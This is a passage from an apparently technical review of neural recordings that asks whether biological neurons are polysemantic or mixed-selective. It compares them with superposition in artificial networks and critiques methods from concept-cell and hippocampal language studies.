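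To correct for this, they compared each neuron's correlation with the values from its own session against its correlations with values from other sessions, where any relation must be spurious. When they applied this test to earlier rat recordings that researchers had taken as evidence of value neurons, the share of neurons that passed fell from 32 per cent to 3.6 per cent. This shows that drift could have produced most of the evidence for value neurons in those recordings. It doesn't show that the neurons are unrelated to value, because the stricter test also detects fewer real cases (29 per cent of simulated value neurons, compared with 42).

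*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses a similar control for stimuli whose order the experimenters set. The researchers generated artificial sessions with the same random procedure used for the real session, and measured how well the recorded activity matched each artificial one. Simply shuffling the trials would not work, because it destroys the slow changes that cause the problem.

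Drift creates false preferences whenever similar stimuli occur close together in time. If an experimenter shows all the animals in the first half of a session and all the tools in the second, a neuron whose recorded activity slowly fades will seem to prefer animals. Shuffling the pictures on each pass prevents this. The topics in a story keep their order, however, and a passage about a dog may last for minutes, which is as long as the gain fluctuations that Goris and colleagues describe. A suitable control would pair the recorded activity with the words of a different story.

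Yan and Hayden tested for drift by checking whether a neuron's preferences differed more between stories that were further apart in the session. The preferences did not, which is evidence that drift doesn't explain the differences between stories. The check doesn't test whether slow changes in firing happened to match the topics within one story.

### Movement and arousal

Different pictures can also affect the subject in the same way. Pictures of a snake and a bar of chocolate may both make someone more alert, widen the pupils and prompt a small movement. A neuron that follows alertness will then respond reliably to both, in any order, and the response will pass every statistical control described so far. An experimenter who considers only the pictures will call the neuron polysemantic, even though its firing has a single cause.

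Recording other neurons at the same time can help to show whether a neuron has several preferences or only seems to. Lin, Okun and colleagues (2015), in *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability*, found that two factors explain much of the variability that neurons in the visual cortex share: a gain that multiplies every neuron's response to the stimulus, and an offset that adds activity regardless of the stimulus and affects some neurons more than others. The gain exaggerates preferences that a neuron already has, but the offset can create apparent new ones, because a neuron that is sensitive to it will seem to respond to any picture that happens to raise it.

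If many neurons with different preferences all become more active for the snake and the chocolate, a shared state is the likely cause. An experimenter who has recorded pupil size, eye position and movement can compare responses to the same picture when the subject was alert and when the subject was not. A response to the picture itself should appear in both cases. The experimenter can also test other arousing pictures, much as pictures of snakes and ferrets were used to test whether a unit in an image network detected sleekness.

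### When a second preference stays hidden

Precautions against false preferences make real ones easier to miss. With the corrected threshold of 10 spikes, the dog-and-clock neuron reaches significance on only 8 per cent of showings of a dog or a clock. In a session that shows every picture once, the chance that at least one dog and at least one clock reach the threshold is 34 per cent, and the chance that neither subject does is 17 per cent. In the remaining 49 per cent of sessions only one subject reaches it, and a researcher who relied on this result alone would wrongly report a monosemantic neuron.

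Failing a significance test does not show that a response is absent. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein give an example with simulated neurons that followed the animal's probability of choosing one action over another, which correlates with the values of both actions. The standard test detected both correlations in 14 per cent of these neurons and only one in 38 per cent. The usual rules would have classed that 38 per cent as selective for a single action's value. A researcher who claims that a neuron does not respond to clocks should estimate the response and report how large it could be, given the data.

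Low firing rates have a similar effect. If a quiet cell averages 0.2 spikes for most pictures and 0.6 for clocks, its response triples, but it still fires no spikes on 55 per cent of the showings of a clock. The quietest cells may not appear in the data at all, because electrodes detect only cells that fire, and sorting requires enough spikes from each cell to determine their shape. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* estimates that the electrodes in one large set of mouse recordings picked up the equivalent of 42,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, where about 90,000 excitatory cells are known to exist.

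A small set of stimuli can miss some of a neuron's preferences even when the recording is perfect. Suppose that some neurons respond to both dogs and clocks, and that each makes up 1 per cent of the pictures an experimenter might choose. A random set of 20 pictures has a 3 per cent chance of including both and a 30 per cent chance of including only one. Among the neurons that respond to anything in their set, about nine would show one preference for every one that showed both. Bausch and colleagues used four preselected pictures and five contexts in each session, and required significance at the 0.001 level for each neuron. That design suits their study of how the brain combines a picture with its context, but it can't show that a neuron responding to one of the four pictures would ignore the thousands of others that a person could recognise.

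### A sequence of checks

The checks below run in the order in which an experimenter can carry them out.

| | Check on a biological neuron | For an artificial unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Show varied stimuli several times, in a new random order each time, while recording movement and pupil size | Variety only |
| 2 | Estimate how many of the unit's spikes could come from other cells, or how far neighbouring light could affect the signal | Never needed |
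| 3 | Confirm that the responses in two halves of the repeats correlate more than in shuffled data | Never needed |
| 4 | Find candidate preferences in one half, then test each separately in the other, correcting for the number of tests | New inputs replace repeats |
| 5 | Repeat the test against artificial sessions that preserve slow drift | Never needed |
| 6 | Check that each response remains when alertness and movement are the same | Never needed |
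| 7 | Show new examples of each preference, and of any broader category that might unite them | Needed |
| 8 | State how large a response to the other stimuli could have gone unnoticed | Needed only for inputs not tried |

The preferences of a neuron that fails the third check are unknown, so it should count as neither monosemantic nor polysemantic in an estimate of how common polysemantic neurons are. A neuron that fails the fifth or sixth check may also respond to the stimuli themselves, which a better-designed session might reveal.

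Check 7 is the only one that bears on whether the preferences are unrelated, and it is equally hard in both fields. In a network, a researcher can run it on a million new inputs in an afternoon. But in a patient, the researcher has to run it while the electrode is in place and can still record the same cell, so they have to choose the new pictures within hours or days of finding the first ones.

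## Mixed selectivity in animals performing controlled tasks

Research on mixed selectivity relies mainly on tasks that animals are trained to perform. The experimenter chooses the variables and can repeat every combination of them many times, which makes it much easier to confirm that a neuron responds to two things. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, count a neuron as mixed only if the variables it responds to are statistically independent. They regard purely selective neurons as the exception in the cortex, common mainly where sensory signals arrive and motor commands leave.

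### How an interaction adds a dimension

Take two variables with two values each: which of two pictures an animal sees (x = 0 or 1) and which of two rules applies (y = 0 or 1). A neuron's average response to the four combinations always fits the equation

r = b₀ + b₁x + b₂y + b₃xy

b₀ is the response when x and y are both 0, b₁ is the effect of the picture, and b₂ is the effect of the rule. The interaction, b₃, is the difference between their combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. In a purely selective neuron, only one of b₁ and b₂ is nonzero, and b₃ is 0. In a neuron with linear mixed selectivity, b₁ and b₂ are both nonzero and b₃ is 0. If b₃ is nonzero, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Vaccari and colleagues write that experimenters have found linear mixing only marginally.

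The distinction depends on the scale used to measure the firing rate. A neuron with firing rate r = (1 + x)(1 + y), much like the gain fields described earlier, has an interaction of 1, but the logarithm of its firing rate is the sum of an effect of x and an effect of y.

Of the four neurons in the table, A responds to the picture, B to the rule, C to their sum, and D only to picture 1 combined with rule 1. The last column shows "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. An animal has to compute XOR if the rule reverses the correct response to each picture.

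| x | y | A = x | B = y | C = x + y | D = xy | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear readout, a simple model of a downstream neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and responds if the sum exceeds a threshold. It can't compute XOR from A and B. To do so, it would have to stay silent when both inputs are 0, so its threshold couldn't be negative. It would also have to respond to A alone and to B alone, so each weight would have to exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the weights would also exceed it, and the readout would wrongly respond when both inputs are 1.

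Adding C doesn't help, because C is A + B and the four conditions still lie in a plane. Neuron D moves the fourth condition out of that plane, so the conditions become the corners of a tetrahedron. The weighted sum A + B − 2D is then 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR. There are 16 ways to divide four conditions into those that trigger a response and those that don't. A linear readout can make 14 of these divisions with A, B and C, and all 16 with D as well.

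Nonlinear mixing can arise without a special design. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated networks of 1,000 units with fixed random connections, and 99.9 per cent of the units showed an interaction between the choice and the phase of the task. Finding mixed neurons in a brain is therefore weak evidence that evolution or learning produced them for a purpose. Evidence of a purpose has to show what the mixing contributes to behaviour.

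### Twenty-four conditions in the prefrontal cortex

Rigotti and colleagues looked for such evidence in 2013, using recordings of 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects in turn and had to remember them and their order through a delay. In the recognition version of the task, it then saw another sequence and released a bar if the sequence matched. In the recall version, it saw three objects on the screen and had to look at the two it remembered in their original order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the three remaining objects, so the two versions of the task gave 24 conditions in total.

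Many neurons showed nonlinear mixing. One responded to a particular object when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. The researchers added noise to the data so that each neuron's average response was the same for both versions of the task. A decoder could still identify from the whole population which version the monkey was performing, because the neurons' responses to individual conditions differed. This information could not have been recovered from a list of each neuron's average preferences.

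Noise makes the dimensionality of neural activity difficult to estimate. Even neurons unaffected by the task would have slightly different average activity in each of the 24 conditions, and these chance differences could span as many dimensions as real ones. Rigotti and colleagues therefore considered the 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to divide the conditions into two groups. They estimated how many of these divisions a linear readout could learn from some trials and then perform correctly on others. Their estimate of the dimensionality is the base-2 logarithm of the number of divisions the readout could learn, so it can't exceed 24.

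In the delay after the second object, the estimate reached 24 dimensions. To study populations of more than 237 neurons, the researchers added artificial ones by swapping the object labels on real neurons' responses. They also simulated a population of purely selective neurons, matching its noise level to the recordings so that noise alone would not explain a difference between the populations. The simulated population stayed below 8 dimensions, the limit set by the design. Purely selective neurons can provide three dimensions for the first object, three for the second and one for the version of the task, and this way of counting adds one for the readout's threshold.

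High dimensionality alone doesn't show that neurons are mixed in a disorderly way, because 24 neurons that each responded to just one, different condition would also have a dimensionality of 24. Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out by checking that neurons typically responded in many conditions and that the most selective ones contributed little to the result.

Slow drift could also cause apparent mixing. The monkeys performed the two versions of the task in blocks of 100 to 150 trials, so if a neuron's gain changed between blocks, its response to an object would appear to depend on the version. But drift between blocks can't explain why the dimensionality was also close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials within the recall task alone, because the order of the objects varied from trial to trial.

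When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the dimensionality fell significantly. They apparently still remembered the objects, since a decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects as well on error trials as on correct ones. The difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials remained when the researchers removed the linear part of the mixing, but became negligible when they removed the nonlinear part. This links nonlinear mixing to correct behaviour, but it doesn't show that losing the mixing caused the mistakes, since something else, such as distraction, could have disturbed both.

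### Whether mixed neurons form types

Mixed neurons could still fall into a few groups, each with its own mixture. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this categorical mixing from category-free mixing, in which the mixture varies from neuron to neuron without forming groups. The difference affects dimensionality because neurons with identical responses together contribute at most one dimension. A population with five types of neuron, each type responding identically, can't have more than five dimensions, however many neurons it contains.

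A clustering program will divide any cloud of points into groups, so a test for types of neuron needs a null model, which describes how the data would look if there were no types. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats that judged whether a series of flashes, clicks or both was fast or slow. They treated each neuron's responses as a direction and measured the angles between neighbouring directions. Their null model was a set of random directions spread evenly, and if there were types, the measured angles would be smaller than the angles in this model. They found no evidence of types, but they did find that the network's activity varied along different dimensions when the rats were deciding and when they were moving.

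Hirokawa and colleagues reported the opposite in 2019 for the rat orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value. They found distinct groups of neurons, each of which followed a decision variable such as the rat's confidence in its choice. They used a stricter null model, drawing artificial neurons from a Gaussian cloud (a many-dimensional bell curve) with the same covariance as the data. The cloud is stretched in the same directions as the real population but has no separate clumps. A comparison with evenly spread directions would wrongly suggest types if most neurons in an area responded strongly to movement and weakly to everything else, because their directions would bunch together even though they formed a single group. Such bunching would have pushed Raposo and colleagues towards finding types, so it can't explain why they found none.

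*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test so far, covering 43 regions of the mouse cortex. It uses recordings by the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members all train mice on the same task. A mouse turns a wheel to bring a visual stimulus to the centre of a screen, and in each block of trials the stimulus appears on one side 80 per cent of the time. For each of 13,733 neurons, the researchers measured sensitivity to eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the stimulus, the mouse's choice and its outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. On average, these variables explained 16 per cent of the variance in a neuron's activity.

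The researchers grouped the neurons in each region by their eight sensitivities and scored how well separated the groups were. They then did the same for artificial neurons drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, a null model based on that of Hirokawa and colleagues. This comparison was essential because some of the apparent groups in the primary visual cortex also appeared in the artificial data.

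Only about 20 of the 43 regions had the 50 usable neurons that the test required. Three of them showed clear clusters after correction for the number of tests: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that serves the forelimb. All three are primary sensory areas, but five other parts of the primary somatosensory cortex failed the test. Clusters also appeared when the researchers pooled neurons from all the regions that had failed, because different regions tend to have different mixtures.

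*Nature* published the work on 15 July 2026, according to the commentary *The Brain as a Network of Meaning*. In the title, "highly separable" replaced the preprint's "always high-dimensional". In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the researchers describe specialist neurons as exceptions. But a neuron can belong to a type without being a specialist. One of the groups in the primary visual cortex combined the side and contrast of the stimulus with the mouse's choice, so its neurons had both categorical and mixed selectivity.

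Other results suggest that frontal areas contain distinct types of neurons. Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, analysed 20,000 neurons from one part of the mouse frontal cortex and found response profiles that recurred from mouse to mouse, with distinct populations for stimulus, choice and action. Posani and colleagues had an average of about 320 neurons per region before exclusions, so they could have missed types visible only in a larger sample. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, grouped neurons once without reference to any variable and once by candidate variables, then measured how far the two groupings agreed beyond chance.

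Liam Paninski, a senior author of the 43-region study, suggests in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that earlier studies overlooked quieter, less selective cells because they typically used a single electrode. The choice of task could also explain the disagreement. The mouse task didn't vary the size of the reward, for example, so it was poorly suited to finding types that respond differently to value. Some types may show up only across several tasks. Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026) describes evidence for clusters of prefrontal neurons that perform the same computation in different tasks.

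Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier results about the layers of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex without assuming that each neuron encodes a single variable. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, they report that the conclusions about how the layers are organized don't depend on that assumption.

### More dimensions than variables, or more features than dimensions

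The monkeys' prefrontal neurons represented three task variables in as many as 24 dimensions. In superposition, by contrast, a network represents more features than it has units. One of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, for example, represented 80 features with 20 units. Neuroscientists value mixed selectivity because it spreads a few variables over many dimensions, which lets a simple readout combine them in any way the animal might need.

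The expansion also requires many neurons. Ten variables with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and a population needs at least 1,023 neurons for a linear readout to divide those combinations in every possible way. Tye and colleagues conclude that a simple circuit can't encode all possible mixtures at once, and suggest that brain rhythms and chemical signals determine which variables the circuit mixes at a given time.

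Only one condition occurs at a time, so a population could hold the monkeys' 24 conditions in superposition by placing them around a circle in a plane, 15 degrees apart. A readout pointed at one condition would give 1 for that condition and at most 0.97 for any other. With very little noise, a threshold between these values would identify each condition, so two dimensions would hold 24 recoverable features. But a linear readout could divide the points on this circle into two groups in only 554 of the 16.8 million possible ways. Rigotti and colleagues estimated that the recorded population allowed all 16.8 million. Its high dimensionality is therefore evidence against superposition of these 24 conditions. The same neurons might still hold thousands of other features in superposition, which an experiment with 24 conditions could not reveal.

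The 16.8 million yes-or-no answers recoverable from 24 dimensions all follow from a single fact, which of the 24 conditions occurred. They would be an extreme case of superposition if any function of the input counted as a feature, as in the loosest definition that Elhage and colleagues consider. In the four-condition example, neurons A, B and D make all 16 possible answers available. It would be strange to say that these three neurons store 16 features, because a count of features is informative only if the features can vary separately.

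High dimensionality would not be evidence of superposition even with many more stimuli. A population of 100 neurons has at most 100 dimensions, and sufficiently varied stimuli will fill them whether the neurons represent 100 perpendicular features or 1,000 overlapping ones. Dimensionality becomes useful when researchers also have a list of recovered features, because they can then check whether there are more features than dimensions.

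That comparison needs a dependable measure of dimensionality, and the existing measures can disagree. Posani and colleagues used two of them on 16 combinations of four variables. One is the share of possible divisions that a linear readout can perform, which was above 90 per cent in every region. The other is the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the activity along each independent direction. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. If one direction has 70 per cent of the variance and the other three have 10 per cent each, the ratio is only 1.9, although a readout can still use all four if the noise is low enough. The participation ratio was lowest in sensory areas and rose towards cognitive ones.

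von Nicolai, Brincat and colleagues, in *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, found the reverse in monkeys, with dimensionality falling from sensory to frontal cortex. The two studies differed in species, task and stimuli, any of which can change the result. Training matters too. When macaques learned an XOR rule from scratch, activity in their prefrontal cortex was at first high-dimensional and randomly mixed, then became low-dimensional and specific to the rule, according to recordings published in June 2026. The number of dimensions in an area is therefore not a fixed capacity that researchers can measure in one task and compare with the number of features found in another.

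### When mixing makes stimuli harder to recover

Nonlinear mixing helps a readout combine variables, but mixing can also make each variable harder to recover. Orhan and Ma analysed this problem mathematically in 2015 for neurons that respond to several stimuli at once. They found that some common forms of mixing can severely limit how well a decoder can recover the individual stimuli, usually more than even a large increase in noise would. The effect grows with the number of stimuli.

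A simple case with two neurons illustrates the problem. Suppose that the neurons' responses are x + wy and wx + y, where x and y are the strengths of two stimuli, and that each response also has independent noise with variance σ². A decoder that knows w can solve the two equations for x, but this amplifies the noise. The variance of its error is

σ² (1 + w²) / (1 − w²)²

This is σ² with no mixing, 2.2σ² at w = 0.5, and 12.7σ² at w = 0.8. At w = 1 the neurons give identical responses, and no decoder can separate the stimuli. The error grows because the patterns overlap. If the second neuron's response were −wx + y instead, the patterns would be perpendicular, as in the rotated layer, and the error would be no larger than without mixing. Orhan and Ma likewise found that some forms of mixing do no harm, and that differences in mixing among neurons can reduce the harm.

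Their result doesn't apply directly to superposition, because their decoder has to recover several stimuli that are present together. With w = −0.5, the error variance in the two-neuron case is again 2.2σ² if both stimuli are always present. Suppose instead that the stimuli almost never occur together, and the decoder reads each one along its own pattern and then applies a ReLU. When x occurs alone, the variance of its reading before the ReLU is only 0.8σ², because both neurons carry information about x. The reading for y averages −0.8x, which the ReLU turns into zero unless the noise is large. The overlap that increases error when both stimuli are always present therefore adds little error when they rarely occur together.

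Task variables are more like the stimuli in Orhan and Ma's analysis than like sparse features, because experimenters choose only a few and each has a value on every trial. In the monkeys' task, a given object came first on a quarter of the trials, assuming that all four were equally common. Treated as an on-off feature, it has a kurtosis of about 2.3. The model that Scherlis and colleagues analysed predicts no superposition for it, because its kurtosis is below 3. The model also predicts none for the version of the task. The mouse study had eight variables and at least 50 neurons in every region it tested, so each variable could have had its own dimension.

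Natural speech and large picture collections contain many rare features that vary separately, but most of them don't recur as often as the conditions in a controlled task.

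## Neurons in the human hippocampus: single concepts or many unrelated words

If the brain uses superposition, word meaning is a likely place to find it, because speech contains many rare features. But for twenty years, the best-known recordings from the human hippocampus have suggested nearly the opposite of superposition, with concept cells that each seem to respond to a single person or thing.

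### Concept cells

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobes of eight patients with epilepsy, in the hippocampus, the amygdala and two adjoining areas. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made at least one unit respond, and soon afterwards showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things, mixed with other pictures. Every picture appeared six times, for a second each, in random order.

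A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median spike count between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared was at least two and more than five standard deviations above the average baseline. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures. Fifty-one units responded to a particular person, building, animal or object across very different pictures. One unit averaged 4.85 spikes for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and barely fired for other pictures, including photographs of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

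Eight of the 51 units responded to two people, or to a person and an object. Six of the eight were multi-units, which combine spikes from several neurons. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) report in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* that neighbouring neurons in this region typically respond to unrelated things. Some of the double responses may therefore come from two cells that each responded to one thing.

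Other double preferences have a link that an outsider could miss. One multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and the patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House. Arruda and Quian Quiroga show a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. They attribute such responses to associations learned from experience. On their account, a neuron that responds to one person may start responding to another after the patient meets both at the same event. The patient would then associate the two people, but hardly anyone else would, and a similarity measure based on general text would score them as unrelated.

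### How many concepts per cell

Quian Quiroga and colleagues suspected that each cell also responds to things they had not shown it, because a short search is unlikely to find the only thing that drives a cell. They therefore did not conclude that each cell stands for one concept.

In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. They defined a as the fraction of all stimuli to which a neuron responds. If every value of a is equally likely beforehand, and the neuron responds to s of S pictures, the probability density of a is

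(S + 1) × C(S, s) × aˢ(1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. A single neuron reveals little. If it ignores all of 100 pictures, the average value of a is still 1 in 102, which would amount to about a hundred of the 10,000 or more objects that an adult can recognise. Waydo and colleagues therefore pooled the neurons within each session, using 1,425 units from 34 sessions.

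With the threshold of five standard deviations, a, the share of objects to which a neuron responds, averaged 0.54 per cent. With a threshold of three, it averaged 1.2 per cent, and the researchers settled on a likely range of 0.2 to 1 per cent. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, 0.54 per cent means that each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them. Each object would activate about 5 million neurons.

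Such a neuron would usually seem to respond to only one concept. Suppose it responds to 0.54 per cent of things, and an experimenter shows the person pictures of 88 unrelated things, the average number of pictures in these sessions. The neuron will respond to none of them 62 per cent of the time. When it does respond, 78 per cent of the time it will respond to exactly one picture.

The estimate depends on treating all neurons as equally selective. For a typical session, the model predicts that about 16 units will respond to at least one picture and that about 18 pictures will drive at least one unit. The averages in the data were 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures. Nearly as many pictures as predicted drew a response, but from only about half as many units, which suggests that some neurons respond to many more things than average and others to very few or none. Waydo and colleagues regard their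 estimate as an upper bound, because electrodes miss silent cells and the pictures were chosen to be familiar. They also mention that these cells may instead track what is recent or familiar, with each responding to one or a few of perhaps hundreds of things currently in memory.

Concept-cell research therefore never implied one concept per neuron. Whether a cell that responds to a hundred concepts is polysemantic depends on how those concepts are related, which Waydo and colleagues' calculation does not show.

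### Forty-seven minutes of stories

Yan and Hayden approached the question with natural speech. Their 15 patients listened to six stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, which together last 47 minutes and contain 7,346 words. To measure meaning, the researchers used embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents words. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. They took the embedding of each noun from layer 36 of GPT-2, reduced it to 100 principal components (the directions along which the embeddings vary most), and fitted a linear model to each of the 498 neurons:

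predicted firing = b₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Here x₁ to x₁₀₀ describe the noun and w₁ to w₁₀₀ are the neuron's weights. The researchers scored each model by how much better it predicted held-out responses than a constant did. They could also decode individual words from the population's activity, many of them exactly. Nouns with similar embeddings produced similar patterns of activity, and the match became closer as they included more neurons.

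They then sorted the population's responses into 13 modules, each a weighted combination of all the neurons, and compared the meanings of each module's top words with those of random words. In one module, the top words were closer in meaning than random words. In eight they were indistinguishable from chance, and in four they were further apart. Individual neurons' preferred nouns also tended to be further apart in GPT-2's embedding space than random nouns, for every list length from 10 to 100.

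Two further measures describe how widely a neuron spreads its firing over words. Lifetime sparseness is near 1 if the neuron fires for a single word and near 0 if it fires equally for all of them. It averaged 0.369. Normalized entropy, which is 1 for equal firing and lower for more selective firing, averaged 0.910. The researchers also simulated concept cells that each responded to between 0.2 and 1 per cent of words, the range that Waydo and colleagues had proposed, and these were far more selective than the real neurons.

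From these results, Yan and Hayden conclude that hippocampal neurons are polysemantic.

### What a neuron with no preferences would score

Concept cells are one comparison, and a neuron whose firing does not depend on the word is the other. If that neuron fires like a Poisson process with an average of μ spikes per word, and each word occurs once, its expected lifetime sparseness is close to 1/(1 + μ). The table gives this and two other measures for 1,000 words. The concept cells in the last two rows respond to five of the words and have no noise.

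| Neuron | Lifetime sparseness | Entropy | Apparent information (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences, 0.5 spikes per word | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| No preferences, 1.7 spikes per word | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| No preferences, 5 spikes per word | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Concept cell: 5 spikes or none | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Concept cell: 12 spikes or 2 | 0.11 | 0.996 | 0.08 |

The recorded averages of 0.369 and 0.910 lie well within the range for neurons with no preferences. Averaging over several occurrences of each word would make such neurons look even less selective. In the last row, a concept cell with some background firing also gets almost the highest possible entropy, because most of its spikes are unrelated to its concept. Real concept cells can have such a background. For example, the multi-unit that responded to the Sydney Opera House had a baseline of 2.64 spikes.

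Yan and Hayden recognised that noise could make a neuron look broadly tuned, and calculated the information in its firing to rule this out. They used a measure that Skaggs and colleagues devised for cells that fire at particular places. In its per-word form it is

I = Σ pᵢ rᵢ log₂(rᵢ/r̄)

where pᵢ is how often word i occurs as a share of all words, rᵢ is the neuron's average response to it, and r̄ is the neuron's overall average. The recorded neurons carried more information per word than the simulated concept cells.

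A neuron with no preferences carries no information, but chance differences between its responses always make the sum positive. As the table shows, such a neuron appears to carry about four times as much information per word as a perfect concept cell that fires five spikes or none. The measure also increases with a neuron's overall firing rate, so a cell that is silent for most words tends to score lower. The usual remedy is to subtract the average score of shuffled data. The summary published with Yan and Hayden's preprint doesn't describe this correction, or a comparison with a shuffled neuron for the sparseness and entropy measures.

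The researchers have better evidence that the neurons respond to meaning. If the neurons had no preferences, a model should not be able to predict their held-out responses, and words should not be decodable from the population's activity. In another test, the researchers split words into high and low on each of the 100 components, trained a classifier on 70 per cent of the words and tested it on the rest. The classifier beat both chance and a shuffled baseline.

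Held-out tests can still succeed for other reasons. Brain activity and speech both change slowly, so a held-out word resembles its neighbours in the training set. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026) examined an untrained version of GPT-2 that had seemed to predict brain activity surprisingly well. When the researchers held out continuous stretches of the recording, the position and rate of words explained more than 98 per cent of what the untrained model could predict. Those data came from voxels and larger electrodes, but *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* (2025) reports that hippocampal neurons also encode where a word falls within its clause. A neuron that fires most at the ends of clauses would respond to many unrelated nouns, regardless of their meaning.

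Replacing the embeddings with random numbers would be a useful check. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026) gives every word its own random list of 300 numbers that identifies the word but carries no information about its meaning. If GPT-2's embeddings predict a hippocampal neuron better than these random lists do, shared meaning is a more likely explanation than word identity alone.

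### Peaks among 50,000 nouns

Yan and Hayden's pictures of polysemantic neurons show predicted responses, not recorded ones. They used each neuron's linear model to predict its firing for 50,000 nouns, at least 85 per cent of which cannot have occurred in the stories. They then plotted the nouns on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours together, and looked for dense patches of nouns with high predicted firing, which they call modes. Example neurons had several modes spread widely over the map.

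A linear model's predictions rise steadily in one direction through the embedding space, so the highest values lie at one edge of the cloud of words and there are no separate peaks. Suppose that word embeddings have only two components, that dogs sit at (1, 1) and clocks at (1, −1), and that everything else has a first component near 0. A neuron with weights (1, 0) gets the same high prediction for dogs and clocks. A map that keeps neighbours together will place dogs and clocks in different patches, so the neuron will appear to have two peaks, although its model depends only on the first component. With 100 components, words can have the same prediction and differ along 99 other directions.

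Almost any set of weights, including random ones, could therefore produce scattered patches. A researcher could test this by drawing random weights, using them to predict responses to the 50,000 nouns, and putting those predictions through the same map and clustering. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the equivalent check on BERT by comparing its neurons with random directions.

The researchers did test whether their fitting method, ridge regression, had artificially spread each neuron's preferences by giving every component at least a little weight. They repeated the analysis with non-negative components and a method that sets most weights to exactly zero, and the results did not change, which rules out the spreading of weights as the cause. But the alternative model is also linear, so its predictions still rise in a single direction.

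Simulated concept cells showed narrow peaks on the same kind of map. If the researchers got these peaks by fitting the linear model to the cells' simulated spikes, then the method can detect narrow tuning when it exists. If they drew the peaks directly from the simulation, the contrast doesn't test whether it can.

Yan and Hayden also found that the modes are more evenly spaced and more uniformly spread over directions than expected by chance. The modes do not form the hexagonal pattern of grid cells, which help animals navigate. Clustering can produce even spacing because it merges patches that lie close together. A fair comparison would apply the same clustering to predictions from random weights.

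### Why preferred nouns might be scattered

The scatter of preferred nouns is harder to dismiss. If a neuron had no preferences, its top nouns would be a random selection and should be no more scattered than other random nouns. They were further apart than that, which suggests something besides noise. A concept cell would not be expected to show this scatter either, because its top nouns should be close together.

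One possible cause is that some nouns are much rarer than others. Suppose a neuron averages one spike per word, whatever the word is. It has an 8 per cent chance of firing at least three spikes for a noun that occurs once, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of averaging at least three for a noun that occurs ten times. If the researchers ranked nouns by average recorded firing, the top of the list would be mainly nouns heard once or twice. These are probably more varied in meaning than the nouns that recur throughout a story. Comparing the top nouns with randomly chosen ones does not correct for this, but shuffling the neuron's responses and selecting the top nouns again would.

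If the ranking used predicted firing instead, unusual words could have a similar effect. Suppose all embeddings share a common part with a squared length of 9, and each word adds its own part with a squared length of 1. Two ordinary words have a cosine similarity of 0.9, but two words whose own parts have a squared length of 9 have a similarity of only about 0.5. The words furthest along any direction will tend to be those with large parts of their own, so they will be less similar to each other than random nouns are, regardless of how the neuron responds. Similarly, in BERT, a small number of unusual sentences supplied a large share of the top examples.

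Eight of the 13 modules scored at chance, as random groups of words would. The four scattered modules are more than one would expect from noise, but the researchers measured scatter with fastText, which gives each word a single embedding regardless of context. Earlier work by members of the same group suggests that this choice matters. *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus* (Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues, 2025) found that neural distances between words increased with their distance in a contextual model such as BERT, but decreased with their distance in Word2Vec, which, like fastText, ignores context. A module that looks scattered in fastText could therefore look clustered in a contextual model.

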